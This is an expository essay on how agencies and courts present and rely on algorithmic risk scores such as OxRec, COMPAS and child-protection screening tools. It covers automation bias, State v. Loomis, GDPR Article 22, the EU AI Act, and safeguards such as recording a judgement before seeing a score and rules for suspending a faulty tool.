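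The report no longer includes a rank, because Douglas County's caseworkers looked at nothing else when they had one. The list of records lets a caseworker, or a mother if the agency shows it to her, notice a record that concerns another family. It also helps caseworkers avoid counting the same history twice, once in the score and once when reading the file. The team should open this report only after discussing the new allegation and writing down its own view.

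All three reports use whole numbers. Dividing 120 by 1,090 gives 11.01%, but the decimals suggest a precision that no risk tool has.

### Where caveats fail, and when to show no number

These reports are longer than the outputs they replace, and staff may not read them. Caseworkers in Douglas County had to take a three-hour training course, but Eiermann and colleagues heard some admit that they had not read the materials or did not understand what the scores meant. One explained a high score by saying that "there's a lot of risk factors". In a survey by McPhee and colleagues, 33 staff said that their local tool reported a percentage chance of reoffending, but 18 of the 33 worked in states whose tools had no such data.

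Longer answers from a language model made readers more confident, and a page of statistics about a defendant could similarly make a weak flag look scientific. This is a reason to put the rate in the first lines and leave most of the validation details to a public document.

An accurate overall rate can also hide errors for particular groups. Suppose a tool that ignores sex gives each of 500 men and 500 women a 20% chance of reoffending, and 150 men and 50 women reoffend. The total of 200 matches the prediction, but the true rate is 30% for the men and 10% for the women. Pollanen recommends publishing a tool's performance for each demographic group. This is sound advice, but an agency with only a dozen flagged people in a group should state that it cannot conclude much about the tool's performance for that group.

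In some situations the best report contains no number:

- The agency knows that the software is faulty. The Dutch probation services went on using OxRec for months after the Inspectorate had warned them.
- The person differs from everyone in the validation data, or the tool cannot take in a fact that clearly matters. An officer who knows that a man has psychoses should not receive an OxRec percentage that assumes he has none.
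- The tool has several parts and nobody has combined them properly. The manuals for the three Dutch tools for sexual offences require a combined score when officers use more than one, but the software does not calculate it, so officers may combine the results wrongly themselves.
- The decision is about something else. A court deciding whether a man committed a burglary should not learn that he has a high chance of reoffending, because that is not evidence of what he did on the night in question. *Justice at Risk?* describes experiments on whether a "high" or "low" risk rating influences how people evaluate the evidence and decide on guilt.

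The same rule applies to an untested percentage from a chatbot. In each case, the report should explain why the number is missing, or the reader may assume that the risk is low.

### Testing whether staff understood

An agency can test whether staff understand a risk report by asking them a few questions about a real one. For the violence flag, it could ask how many of 100 flagged defendants had a violent arrest, whether that figure covers the period after the trial, and whether the flag takes into account a threat the defendant made yesterday. Someone who answers "most of them" to the first question has misread the flag, and the agency would not discover this by asking staff whether they found the report clear.

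Those who fail need training, and short courses can work. In a study cited by *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, 21% of 160 gynaecologists could work out what a positive mammogram meant. After they learned to turn the percentages into natural frequencies, 87% could. Some kinds of training last longer than others. In an experiment described in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, about 60% of people solved such problems after learning Bayes' formula, and 75% to 90% did after learning to draw frequency grids or trees. Five weeks later, the formula group had fallen to around 20%, while the other group had kept its skill. People who learned the formula and were offered a reward for remembering stayed at about 70%. An agency should therefore repeat its test after a month or two.

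Staff who pass the test may still decide badly, so the agency should test their decisions too. It could give staff closed cases with randomly assigned versions of the report and include some deliberately wrong scores. If staff follow the wrong scores as often as the right ones, the new format has not made them check the scores.

Testing whether a format changes decisions takes a much larger sample than testing whether people understand it. An agency needs about 90 people per format to detect a rise in correct answers from 20% to 39%, the improvement managers showed with natural frequencies. It needs nearly 1,600 decisions per format to detect a fall in detention from 50% to 45%. A single office could run the first test in a week, but the second would take several courts or a few years of ordinary cases.

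Imai and colleagues have shown how to run such a trial in working courts. In Utah, they randomly assigned defendants to two groups and gave judges the Public Safety Assessment for only one of them. Defendants who were arrested again stayed in the same group, so judges saw the score at all of a defendant's hearings or at none. The judges already read the documents and entered their decisions online. A court with a similar system could give judges every defendant's score and randomise only how it is presented, showing the flag alone for half the defendants and the flag with its local rates for the other half.

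## Legal and procedural limits on relying on a score

Under American and European law, officials may usually consider a risk score but are not supposed to let it determine the outcome. Louisiana's parole law, which makes the score binding, is an exception. The limits elsewhere are hard to enforce, because an official who weighed a score and one who simply followed it can write the same decision.

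### Loomis and the written warnings

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges connected with a drive-by shooting. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and a COMPAS assessment that suggested he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected Eric Loomis's three objections to the use of his COMPAS risk score at sentencing. He argued that he could not check the score because the company keeps its weights secret, but the court answered that he had seen the assessment and could dispute it. He argued that a score describes a group and not him, and the court replied that a judge may weigh it along with other information. He also objected that COMPAS takes sex into account. The court held that ignoring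 sex would make the scores less accurate for both men and women.

But the court limited what judges may do with a score. They may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether supervision in the community would be safe. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score has to list these limits, along with five warnings:

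- The company has refused to disclose how it weights the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies question whether COMPAS rates too many people from minorities as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had validated it in Wisconsin.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

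A judge who reads all five warnings does not know how many people with Loomis's score reoffend. The court expected the warnings to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but in experiments, even reports clearer than these warnings have changed few decisions.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack added that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it. This distinction is hard to apply, because considering a score either makes no difference to the sentence or changes it, which the ruling is meant to prevent. Loomis's judge said afterwards that the sentence would have been exactly the same without the score, and the supreme court accepted this. He may have been right, but Green and Chen's experiment showed that people do not always notice how a score has influenced them.

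The ruling works better for low scores. Judges may use them to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, so a low score can help a defendant who would otherwise have gone there. The ruling protects people with high scores only if the judge first decides what sentence to give without a score.

Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to explain on the record the strengths and weaknesses of COMPAS and its relevance to the case. She reported that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool worked and got few answers. The court had also refused a brief from Northpointe, the developer of COMPAS.

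### When the score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that a computer makes alone, if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right does not apply where a law authorises the decision, a contract makes it necessary or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

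An agency could try to avoid Article 22 by having one organisation calculate the score and another sign the decision. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU, 2023) largely ruled this out in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and weights secret. It argued that the lenders made the decisions.

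The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. It also pointed out that, under SCHUFA's argument, the agency would not have to explain the score because it made no decision, and the lender could not because it did not know how the score worked.

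The ruling does not settle how strong the influence must be. Dutch probation officers agree with OxRec in 78% of cases, well short of "almost all". A benefit office that suspended everyone above a cut-off would fall under the ruling much more clearly, even if a caseworker clicked to confirm each suspension. Police and other criminal justice authorities come under a separate EU directive, which has a similar rule on automated decisions.

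### What the EU AI Act requires, and when

The AI Act adds duties that apply even when a person makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing the risk that someone will offend and deciding who is entitled to public benefits. The list does not mention child protection, so it is unclear whether a tool like Allegheny County's would count as high-risk.

The developer of a high-risk system must state its accuracy in the instructions, along with known conditions that make it less accurate. But the Act does not prescribe a measure of accuracy, so a developer could report only an AUC, and the court or agency would have to measure for itself how often a flag is right.

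Article 14 (current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page) requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or override the output, or decide not to use the system in a particular case. Dutch officers have to complete OxRec every time, which is hard to reconcile with the power not to use a system, although letting them override the result may be enough to comply.

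When a system identifies people remotely by their faces, two trained people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police and immigration authorities from this rule where it considers the rule disproportionate, so the people most exposed to wrongful arrest could lose the protection.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on developers when a system's design and the setting in which people use it also cause automation bias. The criticism fits OxRec, because even a perfect warning from its developers would not have stopped the probation services' podcast from comparing officers' own judgement to a coin toss. An inspector would also struggle to prove that an official was unaware of automation bias, so it would be better to test how often staff follow deliberately wrong scores.

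Most of these duties are not yet in force. For systems on the high-risk list, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties to December 2027.

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on predicting crime solely from profiling | 2 February 2025 |
| High-risk duties for new systems on the list | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for older systems whose design changes significantly after that date | The change |
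| The same duties for other older systems used by public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, the Dutch Inspectorate concluded that most duties for OxRec begin on 2 August 2030, because it is an existing system. The 2026 amendment kept that date. But if the probation services substantially redesign OxRec after 2 December 2027, the duties would apply from the time of the redesign. This gives them a reason to finish the redesign before that date, or to put it off.

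The amendment also weakened a duty already in force. Organisations had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, and now they only have to take measures that support their staff's learning.

The Act gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision about them. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this right covers decisions in which a human took part, so it is broader than Article 22 of the GDPR. According to the guide, the right applies from 2 August 2026. The amendment kept that date but postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the right probably has little practical effect yet.

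The Act's definition of AI also leaves out some tools with the same drawbacks. The Inspectorate considers OxRec an AI system because its weights were learned from data, but not the STATIC-99R, because people devised its scoring rules.

Older laws already apply to all of them. The Inspectorate found that the services had broken the GDPR by not assessing the privacy risks of the four tools. It also considers OxRec's use of income and neighbourhood unlawful under equality law, because the services have not shown that these variables substantially improve the predictions or that no reasonable alternative exists.

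### Can human oversight make a bad tool acceptable?

The Inspectorate considers OxRec exempt from the Act's ban on predicting crime solely from profiling, because an officer makes the final estimate, though the tool appears at first sight to fall under the ban. On this reading, the officer's involvement makes the tool lawful whether or not the officer can tell when the score is wrong.

Ben Green objects to this kind of rule in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), a review of 41 policies. He argues that governments require a person to review a tool's output when they want to use the tool but it is too unreliable or too controversial to use on its own. In his view, the review prevents few errors because people are poor at spotting an algorithm's mistakes, but it reassures the public and lets the agency and the vendor blame the official when something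 goes wrong. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt a tool, that it suits the decision and that the planned oversight works.

Some people do spot a tool's errors. Allegheny County's screeners noticed many of the scores that were too low, and the judge in Dane County did better than the tool would have done alone. Both had information that the tool lacked. Removing people from the decision can also make errors more common. In Michigan, fraud findings that the computer made alone were wrong far more often than those in which staff took part, although staff still got nearly half of theirs wrong and the two sets of cases may have differed.

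Defenders of oversight can also point out that banning a tool returns the decision to unaided officials, who make mistakes too. That is a good argument against banning every tool, but it doesn't meet Green's demand for evidence that a particular arrangement works. Green has the stronger case on this point, because the Dutch services had used OxRec for seven years without finding out whether officers departed from it more often when it was wrong.

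Accurate tools may be harder to oversee than poor ones. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites research in which people who trusted a system more were less likely to notice its failures. But a more accurate tool also makes fewer errors. Suppose one tool is wrong in 20 of 100 cases and officials catch half the errors, while another is wrong in 5 and they catch one. The second tool harms fewer people, leaving 4 with a wrong result instead of 10, but each person it scores wrongly has a one in five chance of having the error caught, rather than one in two.

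### Standards of proof

Courts require different degrees of certainty for different decisions. Pollanen compares three of these standards, by analogy, with the share of violence flags that are correct. "More likely than not" means above 50%, "clear and convincing" roughly 75%, and "beyond reasonable doubt" above 95%. In his scenarios, 8% to 17% of flags are correct.

A risk score can be compared with a standard of proof only by analogy, because the standard sets how sure a court must be of a claim, and that claim need not be that the defendant will offend. American federal law allows detention when there is clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would reasonably protect other people. Suppose a law instead allowed detention of anyone in a group with more than a 5% chance of violence. If 120 of 1,090 flagged defendants were arrested for violence, a court could be almost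 certain that the group met this test, although 89% of its members had no such arrest. The standard of proof would be met, but that would not settle whether a 5% chance is enough to justify detention.

The analogy is still useful for challenging a misleading label, because a judge who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably be violent" has the facts wrong, whatever standard the law sets.

A trial is different again because it concerns a past event. A fingerprint at a burgled house is evidence because the burglary could have put it there, whereas a man's risk score would be the same whether or not he broke in. Even a high probability based on group membership seems insufficient at trial. In a well-known example from the philosophy of law, 501 of the 1,000 people at a rodeo climbed the fence without paying. Any given spectator is then slightly more likely than not to have done so, but few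 people think the organisers should win a case against one of them on that figure alone.

Benefit cases often depend on present or past facts too. In HMRC's pilot, 61% of the claimants who remained after the payroll check were ineligible, so each was more likely than not to be ineligible. That was a good reason to ask them for evidence, but it did not prove that any one of them had emigrated, and many could settle the matter with documents. Child protection cases involve both whether a parent has hurt a child and whether the child will be safe, and a score can be relevant only to the second question.

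### Safeguards while the official decides

The simplest safeguard is for officials to record their own judgement before the software shows the score. In its answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (Tweede Kamer, 2026), the Dutch government described OxRec as a "mirror" for the officer's judgement. That description would be fair if officers had to commit to a judgement before seeing the score, but the software does not require this.

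Recording an official's judgement before they see the score reduces anchoring and lets reviewers see what the score changed. The government told parliament that it knew of nobody who had demonstrably received too heavy a punishment because of an algorithm. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because the files do not record what officers thought before they saw the score. If a first entry took five minutes, 43,500 assessments a year would take about 3,600 hours, roughly the work of two full-time officers. Missed cases may be a bigger problem than the extra hours, because officials who have already recorded a judgement may resist a correct score, as some of the Pennsylvania staff may have done.

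Agencies can also require officers to give reasons for following a score as well as for departing from it. This would stop agreement from being the easier option, as it is for Dutch officers. A useful reason would cite a fact that the score does not include, such as a recent threat. Otherwise officers could repeat a person's criminal record, which is already part of the score.

Having officers explain every agreement with the score would take about 2,800 hours a year at five minutes each, and they would probably start copying standard phrases. The software could instead require reasons in a random tenth of these cases, after the officer has agreed with the score, which would take about 280 hours. There is little evidence that such rules improve decisions. Having to answer for decisions reduced automation bias in one experiment, but nobody seems to have tested this design on probation officers.

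### Safeguards before someone loses anything

Notice before a loss helps people who can easily show that a flag is wrong. HMRC's redesigned checks give claimants a month to reply before any suspension. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare recipients are entitled to a hearing before the state stops their payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it held that people on disability benefits are not entitled to a hearing before their payments stop. The court weighed what the person could lose, how likely a mistake was and how far a further safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. An agency that has never measured how often its flags are wrong cannot properly assess how likely a mistake is or how far a safeguard would reduce it.

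When an agency must give notice before stopping a benefit, some payments continue wrongly for a while. In child protection, notice can do much more harm, since a warning could expose a child to immediate danger. An emergency power followed by a prompt hearing works better there, provided that the agency brings evidence of the danger to the hearing and not just the score.

Notice does little for people who no longer have the documents they need, as Robodebt showed. They are better protected if the agency has to prove that it overpaid them. Suppose an agency flags 1,000 claims, of which 400 contain an overpayment. If claimants must disprove the debt and a tenth of the other 600 cannot find their papers, 60 people will be charged money they do not owe. If the agency must prove each debt from employers' records and can do so for 300 of the 400, it will charge nobody wrongly but miss 100 overpayments.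 The second rule is better if a false debt is more than about 1.7 times as bad as a missed overpayment. Most people would probably think it is, at least for someone on a low income.

The agency still needs a rule for people who never answer. It could suspend payments after repeated attempts to reach them, but wait for evidence before recording fraud or claiming money back.

People and their lawyers also need to see the score, the answers behind it and the way the tool combines them. Loomis had the score and the answers, but not the way the tool combined them. OxRec's formula is public, so a defence lawyer with the thirteen answers and the Dutch adjustments could have recalculated a client's percentage and found the error. Apparently none did so before the Inspectorate examined the code. Access therefore helps most when defendants can also afford an expert.

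Companies object that disclosure reveals trade secrets. A court could let a defence expert inspect the weights in confidence, or a state could buy only tools with published formulas. Fraud investigators have a stronger objection, because full disclosure would show people how to avoid being flagged. An agency can meet much of this objection by telling claimants what led it to select their claim, such as a wage record from a named employer, without publishing every rule.

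### Testing a tool and switching it off

Software tests take little work relative to the errors they prevent. An agency can calculate scores by hand for a few dozen invented people and check, after every change to the software, that it gives the same results. Such a test would have exposed OxRec's swapped formulas immediately if the invented people had included some who had been in prison and some who had not.

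Checking whether the percentages in a two-year prediction still match what happens takes at least two years of follow-up, so the results always describe the past. The Inspectorate recommends periodic validation and retraining, and progress reports every six months. *State v. Loomis* was more permissive, allowing Wisconsin to go on using COMPAS without a local validation as long as presentence reports said that none existed. Requiring validation first would have protected defendants from a badly calibrated score but left judges without the tool in the meantime.

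An agency also needs a rule, written in advance, for suspending a tool. When the Inspectorate found the faults in OxRec, it thought the logical response was to fix them quickly or suspend the tool. The services replied that suspension would seriously disrupt their work, and delayed it for months. A rule could require suspension within days if a software fault changes the category of more than 1 in 100 test cases. It should also specify who decides, and require the agency to tell courts which earlier reports may be wrong.

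A rule based on outcomes needs more care, because chance alone can trigger it. If a tool correctly gives 100 people a 20% chance of reoffending, 28 or more will reoffend about 3% of the time. An agency that checked a new group of 100 every month and suspended the tool at 28 would do so needlessly about once every two and a half years. A larger group or a second check would prevent most of these false alarms, but an inaccurate tool would stay in use longer.

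Staff also have to be able to work without the tool. One office could practice this for a week each year, with a colleague reviewing each assessment, as Dutch officers did during the suspension. Some of that week's assessments would probably be worse, but the agency would learn how long the work takes without a score. It also could no longer cite inexperience as a reason to keep using a faulty tool.
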